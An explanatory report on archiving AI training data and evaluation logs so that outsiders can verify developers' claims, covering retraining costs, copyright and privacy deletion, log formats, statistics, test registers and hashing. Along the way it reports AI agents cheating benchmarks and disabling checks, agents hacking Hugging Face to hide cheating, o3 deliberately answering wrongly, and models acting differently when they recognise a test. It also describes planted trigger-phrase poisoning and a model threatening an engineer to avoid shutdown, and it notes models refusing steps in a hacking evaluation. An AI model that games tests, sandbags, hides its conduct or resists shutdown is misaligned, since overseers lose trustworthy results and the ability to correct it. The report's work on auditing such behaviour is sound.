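The simplest use of a training-data archive is to check whether a model had already seen a test's questions. Developers usually search for long runs of matching words, which finds copied questions but misses translated or reworded ones. An outside checker could try a better search, but only with access to the data itself.

Tracing a behaviour to its origin is harder. Suppose a model threatens an engineer who plans to switch it off, and someone blames science fiction in the training data. A search would find stories about such threats, but they might have had no effect. To find out, a researcher would have to train a model without those stories and see whether it still made threats.

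A very small part of the training data can change how a model behaves. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in training data to make models write gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion weights. An archive that was 99.99% complete could therefore lack the documents that explained a fault.

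To check a claim about human feedback, such as that it cut toxic outputs by 80%, outsiders would also need the reward model and the test procedure. Vishwarupe and colleagues say developers almost never release either.

### Why outsiders can't retrain a frontier model

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The training run also took 246 million hours on H100 chips, so a university with 1,000 of these chips would need 28 years to repeat it.

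Newer models are likely to cost more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates, shows that by July 2026 the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the long-run trend continues. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027, though these rest partly on a consultancy's estimates. All these figures are for a single run. To test whether some part of the data caused a behaviour, a checker would need at least two runs, one with that part and one without it, and several of each to be sure that the difference wasn't luck.

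A complete archive would save a checker the cost of working out how to build the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments and generated data. Retraining would still be far too expensive for a checker, but a rival company could afford it. Epoch notes that a competitor who knew what worked could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to protect their data recipe, even from people who could not use it themselves.

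Smaller replications are affordable and can be good experiments. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion weights, filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and further training on such documents did not easily teach it to them. Because the researchers controlled the data, they could attribute the difference to the filtering.

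But training a small model on a dataset can't show what the same data would teach a model with abilities the small one lacks. For example, testing a model that can't plan several steps ahead won't show whether the dataset teaches deception. Testing several sizes helps, and the planted-document result is more convincing because it held across a twentyfold range of model sizes, but frontier models are well outside that range.

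### Models with a complete public record

A few groups have published nearly everything that went into their models, so complete archives are possible. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It published both a collection of about 9 trillion tokens and the mixture of about 6 trillion that it chose from that collection for the main stage of training. It also released its filtering code, checkpoints from during training and the data for the later stages. A researcher can start from the checkpoint before a particular stage, change the data and train again.

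Marin, a project led from Stanford University, runs its experiments in public, including the ones that fail. Its account of training a 32-billion-weight model says the team had to redo the final stage after finding questions from GSM8K, a school maths test, in the data and a flaw in how it had shuffled the documents. A finished dataset would probably not have revealed the shuffling flaw.

Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has up to 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its developers published scripts for rebuilding the data from public sources. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including older copies of their pages.

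OLMo, Marin and Apertus are all small compared with frontier models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each training token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ in total for the larger Apertus model. Grok 4's training took more than 50 times as many if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The open models' data is also easier to publish, because it contains no private chatbot conversations like those OpenAI uses and no news archives obtained under confidential contracts. These models show that keeping a complete record is technically practical, but their developers avoided much of the data that makes it legally difficult.

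### Data that developers may have to delete

A drug company creates most of its trial records itself, with the participants' consent. The FDA tells companies to keep data already collected from people who drop out. AI developers mostly collect material that belongs to other people or describes them, and those people may want it deleted.

Authors sued Anthropic after it downloaded pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an American exception to copyright, but that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a central library. He wrote, "Creating a permanent, general-purpose library was not itself a fair use" (quoted in JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or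 about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books.

The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, "subject to legal preservation obligations", according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. Courthouse News gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment, which the court entered on 20 July 2026. Scanned copies are exempt, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals, which could still change the outcome.

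Destroying the pirated files makes one of Anthropic's statements harder to check. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records Anthropic's assurance that no part of either pirated collection was in the training data of its commercially released models. A checker could search that training data for the books, but Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books, so finding a title would not show which copy it had used. The pirated files might have distinctive typing or scanning errors that would identify the copy. Anthropic could keep fingerprints of the files without keeping the books, if the settlement allows it. The court also rejected an objector's request to delete AI models because it was beyond the settlement's scope, so a model can outlast the data a checker would want to compare it with.

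OpenAI got into trouble for deleting data. It stopped training on two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022, according to a lawyer's letter described by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI copyright cases. A magistrate judge wrote that, by OpenAI's account, these were the only training datasets it had ever deleted, a *New York Daily News* story carried by ArcaMax reports. She ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about why it deleted them. In a post on that order, ChatGPT Is Eating the World slightly overstated the position for developers as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't." A more senior judge reversed the order in February 2026, as JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved* recounts, and Anthropic's main problem was where its books came from. Still, a developer that reads both cases has little reason to volunteer for an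 archive.

European copyright law comes closest to an archive exemption. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations and libraries copy works for computer analysis and keep the copies securely to verify research results. They must have lawful access to the works and make the copies themselves, so the exemption may not cover files that a developer deposits. Companies have a weaker exemption, under which they can keep copies only as long as the analysis requires and copyright owners can opt out.

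American law lets libraries and archives copy a published work to replace a damaged or lost copy, but that exception is much too narrow for archiving training data. An archive would have to rely on fair use. It could argue that a sealed store for checking results is unlike Anthropic's general library, but it could not be sure of winning. In November 2026 a New York judge had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and had yet to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

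EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but makes an exception for archiving in the public interest and for scientific research if erasure would seriously impair that work. A national archive might well qualify, but a developer's private store probably would not unless it served research under proper safeguards.

The New York lawsuit shows that deletion and preservation can conflict sharply. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025) ended the continuing duty in October.

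OpenAI then had to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million conversations with the personal details removed. Its AI redaction tool made over 19 billion deletions, which the judge calculated as more than a thousand per conversation. She called the data "unusable", according to the plaintiffs' motion to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. The sample was not a training set, but OpenAI also trains on users' chats, and anyone archiving them would have the same trouble hiding the identities of the people in them.

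**Unlawful images.** LAION-5B is a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images, which the German nonprofit LAION published for training image models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse among the linked images. LAION withdrew the list and in August 2024 released a new version, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

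No archive should keep such images for checkers to browse, and no general legal exemption allows it. American law requires online services that report such material to preserve it for a year, but this is for investigators. An archive could instead record each removal, with a fingerprint of the image, the date and the reason. Checkers would then know how much the stored data differed from the original.

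**Expiring licences.** A publisher may license its articles for five years and require the developer to delete them afterwards. An archive exemption is unlikely to help the developer, because it agreed to the contract. The EU directive overrides contract terms that would prevent research organisations from using their exemption, but it doesn't do the same for companies. The simplest solution is to write new licences that let the developer keep a sealed copy after the right to train on it ends. Publishers might agree to that more readily than to longer use, since a sealed copy could also help them prove infringement.

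### The inspection room in San Francisco

Lawyers suing OpenAI have examined its training data without the data becoming public. OpenAI agreed to let representatives of a group of authors view it on an offline computer in a secure room at the company's headquarters. They had to show identification, sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their devices outside. They could take notes but not copy any data, according to Futurism, which describes this as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see its training data.

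The court ordered a similar arrangement for the news organisations after a hearing in September 2024. OpenAI had told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. The plaintiffs say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. Austin (2024) reports that OpenAI engineers accidentally erased the search data on one of two virtual machines on 14 November, after the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. The plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. They then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run for them.

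In July 2026 the news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. They allege that the company had been able to search its training data and chat logs all along, and had already searched for their articles. They cite an OpenAI employee's testimony from April 2026, most of which is blacked out in the public copy of the motion. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. These are one side's claims in a bitter lawsuit, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI intended, although there is no doubt that the data was erased.

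Controlled access to training data is therefore possible, and a court can impose it on an unwilling company. The arrangement's main weakness was that OpenAI ran the room, the computers and some of the searches while the visitors were trying to prove a case against it. At YODA, by contrast, a university acts as an intermediary between the drug company and the researcher. An archive for AI data would need an independent host, working search tools and backups of visitors' results. It could keep the ban on copying, which doesn't seem to have caused the worst problems.

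### Substitutes for storing everything

If a developer can't legally archive all its training data, it could describe the data instead. The EU already requires public summaries of training content, like OpenAI's for Astra, and the European Commission published a template for them in 2025. A large developer must list the most heavily used 10% of the web domains it scraped. A newspaper could learn from this list that a developer had scraped its website, but not which articles. Signatories to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also fill in a more detailed documentation form. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the law's transparency requirements. Neither the summary nor the form would let anyone search the training data for a test question.

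A sealed random sample would be better for checking broad claims. With a sample of 10,000 documents, a checker could verify a claim that 2% of the training documents were medical to within about 0.3 percentage points. But the sample could easily miss anything rare. If someone had planted 250 documents in the training data, a sample of one document in 1,000 would have a 22% chance of including any of them.

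A developer could instead keep a manifest that lists a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes if the document changes. A checker could later confirm whether a given document was exactly the same as one in the data. But a test question copied into a longer web page would have a different hash from the question alone. Hashing every run of 13 words would detect the copied question, but anyone who knew the first 12 words of a document could then recover the whole text by trying every likely next word until a hash matched, moving along one word and repeating. A detailed manifest would therefore need controlled access too. It also wouldn't show whether the developer had left documents off the list, a problem that cryptographic proofs of training data try to solve.

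LAION-5B was a kind of manifest, since it held links and captions instead of images. This kept the dataset small and avoided distributing other people's pictures. But many of the linked images have since changed or disappeared, so a list of links is a poor substitute for an archive unless someone else preserves the linked content.

The most useful substitute is probably a service that checks whether a given text was in the data. Ai2 already offers one, OLMoTrace, for its OLMo models. It highlights long passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds, so the size of a dataset is not a good reason to refuse such checks. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has a project that would let outsiders ask approved questions about a private dataset without seeing it. *Auditor in a box* describes a prototype in which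 an open-source language model runs in a sealed part of a computer and carries out checks, agreed by both sides, on private data.

A service that runs exact searches of the training data could settle many disputes about contamination and copying, though it would miss paraphrases. A checker would also need to test the service by searching for passages known to be in the data and for invented ones that couldn't be. This would expose a broken search, but it wouldn't show that a developer had deliberately left an embarrassing collection out of the index.

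## Archiving evaluation logs

An evaluation log is the nearest match to a trial's participant-level data, and it lets an outsider check a score without running the model. Logs are small compared with the weights. The developer creates most of their contents, so fewer third parties can claim a right to have them deleted than with training data. But an archive can only keep what the testing software recorded at the time.

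### What one log contains

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, free software that runs tests on AI models and writes a log of each test. Suppose a developer uses it to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. The test has 500 prompts, and prompt 212 asks for an email impersonating a bank. The table uses the main field names from UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, but the entries are invented.

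| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| status | Whether the run finished | Success |
| eval | The test and its version, the model's name, the settings, the test code and the software packages | Refusal test, version 3 |
| plan | The steps of the test, in order | Send the prompt, collect the answer |
| results | Totals for the whole test | 470 refusals out of 500 |
| stats | Start and finish times, and tokens used | 41 minutes |
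| samples: id and epoch | Which prompt, and which attempt at it | 212, first attempt |
| samples: input and target | The prompt and the desired result | The request for the email; a refusal |
| samples: messages and output | The whole conversation and the final answer | "I can't help with that" |
| samples: scores | The grader's verdict | Refused |
| samples: events | Each model call, tool call and error | One call to the model, one to the grader |
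| samples: error and limit | Anything that cut the attempt short | None |

The "results" field corresponds to the averages in a trial's published report, and each sample to one participant's record.

The model name in a log may cover several checkpoints, so an archive should add a hash of the weights. The log also identifies the saved version of the test code and notes whether anyone had changed the code since saving it. If so, the saved version may not be the code that produced the score. To save space, Inspect normally keeps the raw text of only the first few requests to each model and any that failed, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, so a developer that plans to deposit its logs should turn on full recording before the test.

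When someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value, the editor's name and the reason. With a history like this, outsiders could see which HealthBench scores changed when OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results. But anyone who has the file can alter it without using that function.

A checker can export the settings from a log and use them to repeat the test. UK AISI warns people to retry or rescore only logs they trust, because both operations run code named in the log. An archive should therefore provide an isolated computer for this work, to protect the checker from the developer's files.

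### Formats and reporting standards

Other testing programs write their logs differently, which makes results hard to compare. Every Eval Ever, a community project, has a common format for total scores and individual answers, and tools that convert logs from Inspect and two other widely used programs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined the project's data with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The resulting collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

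A result was flagged as hard to reproduce if it lacked any of a few basic settings, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one. For tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps), no result included either the plan of the test or its limits. Developers and outsiders had both reported scores for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' entries included none.

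A second measure, completeness, is the share of 28 fields, including purpose and known limitations, that someone has filled in for a benchmark. The median was 10.7%, or three fields.

These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. Some of the results come from leaderboards, and a setting missing there may appear in the developer's own report. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description the software could use, which probably explains much of the low median. But the reproducibility flag is lenient, because it ignores the random seed and the hardware. Even if the true figure were 80% instead of 96.5%, most published scores would still lack the settings needed to repeat them.

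Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs had a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold makes no allowance for chance, so chance may explain some of these gaps. Someone with the organisations' logs could find out which ones.

Government guidance on testing is recent and voluntary. In January 2026 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

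The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has since built on that draft with more specific advice about logs. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises testers to keep the full log of the model's answers and a separate log of any AI judge's verdicts. It also advises them to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact test code and all the settings, and to label each log as a trial run, a development run or the final test. These labels would help an archive's users tell discarded trial or development runs from the reported result, provided the developer deposited both.

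That guidance would suit an archive well, but it mainly covers automatically graded question-and-answer tests. It leaves attempts to break a model's safeguards and the special problems of testing agents to other documents. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers some of the most dangerous capabilities and sets out what a developer's report should disclose about a test. But Reuel and colleagues do not count it among the projects that provide a format for the underlying logs, so a developer could follow STREAM and still have no logs ready to deposit.

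### Comparing two runs prompt by prompt

Suppose the model refused 470 of the 500 harmful prompts in the developer's run, and an outsider who repeats the test gets 460 refusals. An outsider who has only the totals would naturally treat the runs as independent samples. The average refusal rate is 93%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.93 × 0.07 × 2/500), or about 1.6 percentage points. The gap of 2 points is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The outsider would probably not investigate further.

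With both logs, the outsider can match the answers to each prompt:

| | Refused in the re-run | Complied in the re-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in the developer's run | 456 | 14 | 470 |
| Complied in the developer's run | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 460 | 40 | 500 |

The model behaved the same way in both runs on 482 prompts. If the runs differed only by chance, each of the other 18 prompts' results would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 in 262,144, or about 1.5%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.03.

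The first calculation didn't show this because it allowed for one run having harder prompts by chance, even though both runs used the same prompts.

A p-value of 0.03 justifies a closer look but doesn't prove anything is wrong. If an archive repeated 100 honest tests a year, chance alone would produce up to about three results this extreme on average. The evidence would also be weaker if several of the 14 prompts were rewordings of the same request, because their results would tend to change together.

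The outsider should next read the 14 pairs of answers. If the two answers in each pair are much the same, the discrepancy probably came from the grader, which the outsider could test by running one grader on both sets. If the model refused outright in the first run and gave full instructions in the second, the outsider may have a different checkpoint or may have left out a safety filter.

### Scores that changed when people read the logs

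Reading logs has exposed scores that were too high because agents found the answers instead of working them out. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They used language models to search some of the logs for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of the findings by hand. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had found the answer online, in either a copy of the test's dataset or a research paper.

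They also found that one of the agent programs they had used for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, contained real test questions among its worked examples. The program came from the benchmark's official code. They had already finished the runs and had to discard the results, although the total scores looked normal.

At CAISI, Hamin and Edelman searched the agency's past logs for cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs, for instance by finding a published solution. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, they succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of the logs and by disabling the checks in 0.2%. These rates are too low to change most comparisons between models. But on an internal test of known security flaws, the rate was 4.8%, because models crashed the target server with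 a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If a model succeeded in 30% of its attempts on such a test, cheating at that rate would account for about a sixth of its successes.

Other scores were too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found a scoring bug in its HCAST tests that had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

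Kirgis and colleagues then examined the airline version of TAU-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. For example, a tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that an agent would get right in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% on the other 25 tasks.

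The doubling is less surprising given that the two averages imply a success rate of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Removing them was bound to raise the score. The researchers also started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to notice faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. Still, an Amazon team examining the same benchmark had flagged 24 tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Fewer than half the tasks may be faulty, but the benchmark clearly had serious faults.

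The logs also showed differences that the scores did not, including one that would matter to an airline choosing a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the valid tasks, but customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is usually more worrying than one that is too high. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a hacking evaluation with unexpectedly poor results. When they read the low-scoring attempts, they found that the model had declined some steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, and that the grader had counted these refusals as failures. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model lacked the skill, even though a person who got around its refusals could perhaps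 have used it to attack a real system.

These cases suggest that some AI scores are too high and others too low, as happened with results in the drug trials. They don't show how often scores are wrong, because researchers tend to publish surprising cases.

SWE-bench provides the best argument for keeping logs after a test is over. Its organisers publish the logs of agents entered on its leaderboard. People later discovered a loophole that nobody had known to look for when the agents took the test. Agents could find a bug's fix in the software's version history, which included later changes. Because the logs were public, outsiders could assess how far this had affected earlier results, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

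### Too much for people to read

Agent logs can be very long. Kapoor and colleagues shared logs containing 2.5 billion tokens of exchanges with models, or about 115,000 per attempt. At four bytes per token, the logs would fill 10 gigabytes and cost about 20 cents a month to store, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 60 working years to read them.

Much of that text is probably repetition, because an agent normally sends the model its whole history at every step. In a run of 1,000 steps, a log that stored each request in full could hold about 500,000 messages, only 1,000 of them new. Inspect can now remove repeated messages and use a different compression method, which together make logs from typical agent tests about ten times smaller. Even if nine-tenths of the 2.5 billion tokens were repetition, reading the rest would take one person six years.

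A language model could read all of it for $250 at the lowest price that Kapoor and colleagues list, 10 cents per million tokens, but it would make some mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the faulty airline tasks, it flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that people had identified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Both were useful for a first pass, but about a third of each model's flags could have been false alarms. NIST describes a way to reduce such errors, in which CAISI has several models review each log and give a confidence from 1 to 10. For its published results, CAISI counted only cases averaging at least 5.

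An archive should not rely only on the developer's models to read the developer's logs. This problem arose when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, independently reviewed transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 700 agents took part, trying to work out how to hide earlier cheating from a scoring check that did not exist, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. The reviewers relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and acknowledged that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying.

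### Test questions, dangerous answers and personal data

Publishing a log can ruin the test it came from, because the log contains the questions and often the correct answers, which may end up in the training data of later models. NIST suggests sharing logs for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. A subset works for finding general faults, such as a bad setting, but an outsider who wants to recompute the total score needs every answer. An archive would do better to publish only a sample and give approved checkers controlled access to the full log.

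Logs from tests of whether a model can help someone make weapons are harder to share. If a developer tests a model without its safeguards, the log may contain working instructions for making a dangerous virus. A stolen log is also easier to use than stolen weights, because anyone can read it without having to run a model. An archive could hide the answers and show only the grader's verdicts, but then nobody could tell whether the grader had mistaken nonsense for real instructions. The few people who check those verdicts would need the expertise to judge the answers and clearance to see them.

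Developers also have commercial reasons to keep logs private. An agent's log may include the developer's system prompt, the design of its tools and the model's private reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers should release logs by default, with restricted access for independent evaluators and some details removed. Some removals, such as a customer's name, would barely affect a checker's work, but removing the reasoning could hide the best evidence of cheating, because a model may write down its plan before acting on it.

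Personal data is usually a smaller problem. In TAU-bench, for instance, a language model plays the airline customers. But a test may reuse real conversations, and an agent with internet access may copy details about real people into its log. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to filter out sensitive or identifying information when they prepare logs for analysis. The archive should record what was removed, so a checker doesn't mistake a gap for a fault in the test.

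In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations. The privacy objections to that order are a poor reason to refuse to archive evaluation logs, except for tests built from users' conversations. The ChatGPT users had not agreed to take part in a test and might have written about their health or marriages, but a developer produces an evaluation log on purpose and can choose prompts that contain no private information.

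### Whether the model recognised the test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The log sometimes contains the clue that revealed the test. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues note that researchers discovered this only later.

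The log may also show that the model noticed it was taking a test and changed its behavior as a result. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Someone who saw only the wrong answers would have concluded that o3 was bad at physics.

But if a model doesn't mention the test, its log can't show whether the model recognised it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns testers that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. A model that refused a harmful request on principle could leave the same log as one that refused because it suspected a test.

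A checker with the stored model could run AgentHarm twice, once with the revealing file path and once with an ordinary one. If the model refused 95% of the tasks with the revealing path and 70% with the ordinary one, the path almost certainly affected the refusal rate, provided there were enough tasks. If it refused 95% both times, it might be reliably cautious, or it might have recognised the test from something else.

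## How outsiders could know the archive is complete and unaltered

A developer that runs a refusal test three times, with refusal rates of 94%, 91% and 85%, could mislead outsiders in two ways. It could deposit only the first log, or it could deposit all three after changing the 85% to 93%. Outsiders could notice the missing logs only if they had a list of what the archive should contain, and the altered log only if they had a way to tell whether a file has changed. Medicine has had both for decades, with mixed results.

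### Trial registers, inspectors and audit trails

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, in 2000. A 2007 law requires sponsors to register many kinds of trial and report the results. Each entry gives the trial's main outcome and planned size, so anyone can later check whether the results are missing or the outcome has changed.

Trial results are often missing, but outsiders can calculate what share is missing only if they have a list of trials to count from. Fagan, in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, cites a study in which only 40.9% of trials had reported results within a year and only 63.8% had reported at all. The FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day for late results, but it took no action until 2021 and had issued only five notices of noncompliance by August 2024.

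Fagan thinks fines suit large companies that hide bad results on purpose, but not university researchers whose grants run out before they write up their results, which takes 4 to 60 hours. Frontier AI developers are more like the large companies. They have the staff to report everything and a commercial reason not to, so fines might work on them if somebody imposed them.

Inspectors can detect altered records by comparing the company's database with the clinic's charts. They would find a discrepancy, for example, if the database listed participant 1047's final blood pressure as 142 and the chart showed 152. FDA rules also require electronic records to have an audit trail, a dated, computer-generated history that preserves the old value after a change. The trail would show who replaced 152 with 142 and when, but not whether a nurse had invented the original reading. To check that, an inspector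 might look for other traces of the visit, such as an appointment book or the pharmacy's record of the pills. Inspectors visit only a sample of clinics, so they miss some altered and invented readings.

These checks work largely because a drug trial involves clinics, ethics committees and hundreds of participants outside the company, so the company can't easily hide it. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing.

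### What a register of AI tests would list

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments require developers to register frontier models before deployment. An entry would include the computing power used in training, a description of the training data, and the methods and results of the developer's tests. Outsiders would learn which models exist, but not which tests are missing, because the developer would fill in the results after seeing them. The registry would be more like a list of approved drugs than a register of trials. To reduce paperwork, developers could also maintain information for only the most capable models in each family, so an early variant like the one in which SecureBio found a fault might never appear.

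A register of tests matters because it is so easy to rerun a test with different settings. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran one experiment in 2,430 versions, varying choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The experiment measured anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

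Developers can select safety test results in the same way. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test on any one run, a developer that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

Registering every run publicly would be impractical, since a developer may run thousands of tests on many checkpoints to monitor training. Vaccaro offers a better rule, borrowed from psychology. Researchers declare in advance which analyses are confirmatory (testing a stated hypothesis) and label everything else exploratory. They register the exact prompts, settings, grader and checkpoint, with a hash if the weights are public, and how many versions of the prompt they tried beforehand.

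A frontier developer's confirmatory tests would be those it plans to cite as evidence that a model is safe to release. Before running each one, it would register the test and the planned number of attempts. It would not need to list exploratory runs publicly, but it would number them and deposit their logs, and it could not later present one as a planned test.

The entry should also include what result would count against release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would add the types of harm, the sampling method and the lowest rate of harm the test could detect. Such entries would stop a developer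 from raising the danger threshold after its model had crossed it.

A developer could still run a test secretly, see that the model passes and then register the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way for researchers to rule this out. It registered its procedure on 25 March 2026 and applied it to models that came out afterwards. Only the first of these, Grok 4.20, counted as the confirmatory test. Nobody can see the results of a model that doesn't exist yet. But a developer has its own models long before the public does, so it would have to register its tests before it finished training. Alternatively, an outsider could choose the questions after the developer had committed to a checkpoint.

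Registering experiments in advance is not standard even in academic AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that the field's conferences and journals did not require it.

### Hashes and dates

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives any file a 64-character fingerprint, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a secret model without revealing anything useful about the model.

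Suppose a developer tests checkpoint A in March and publishes its score and hash. In 2030 investigators ask for the model, and the developer sends B, a safer version it trained later. The investigators hash the file, find that the result doesn't match the published hash, and know they have the wrong model.

But if the developer tested checkpoint A in March and published the hash of checkpoint B, the investigators will receive B and the hashes will match. The match shows that the file hasn't changed since March, but not that anyone tested it. The investigators might still discover the switch by re-running the test and comparing the answers question by question, if the two checkpoints behave differently enough.

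The same applies to logs. If the developer publishes the hash of only the 94% log and deletes the other two, the surviving log will pass every later check. If it instead publishes the hashes of all three on the day of the tests, anyone can see in 2030 that two are missing.

A developer can publish one hash instead of thousands by combining them in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes each log, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. With 5,000 logs, it can later prove that a particular log was among them by revealing that log and about 13 hashes. It can keep the other logs secret, but can't replace one without changing the final hash. Outsiders can't tell from the final hash whether the developer left a log out of the tree.

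A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the software around them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses how Anthropic changed how its Fable model handled certain questions about developing frontier language models, without making this visible to users. After public criticism, Anthropic began visibly passing such questions to another model, Opus 4.8. A developer can make changes like these without touching the weights, so it should also hash the system prompt, filters, inference engine and settings.

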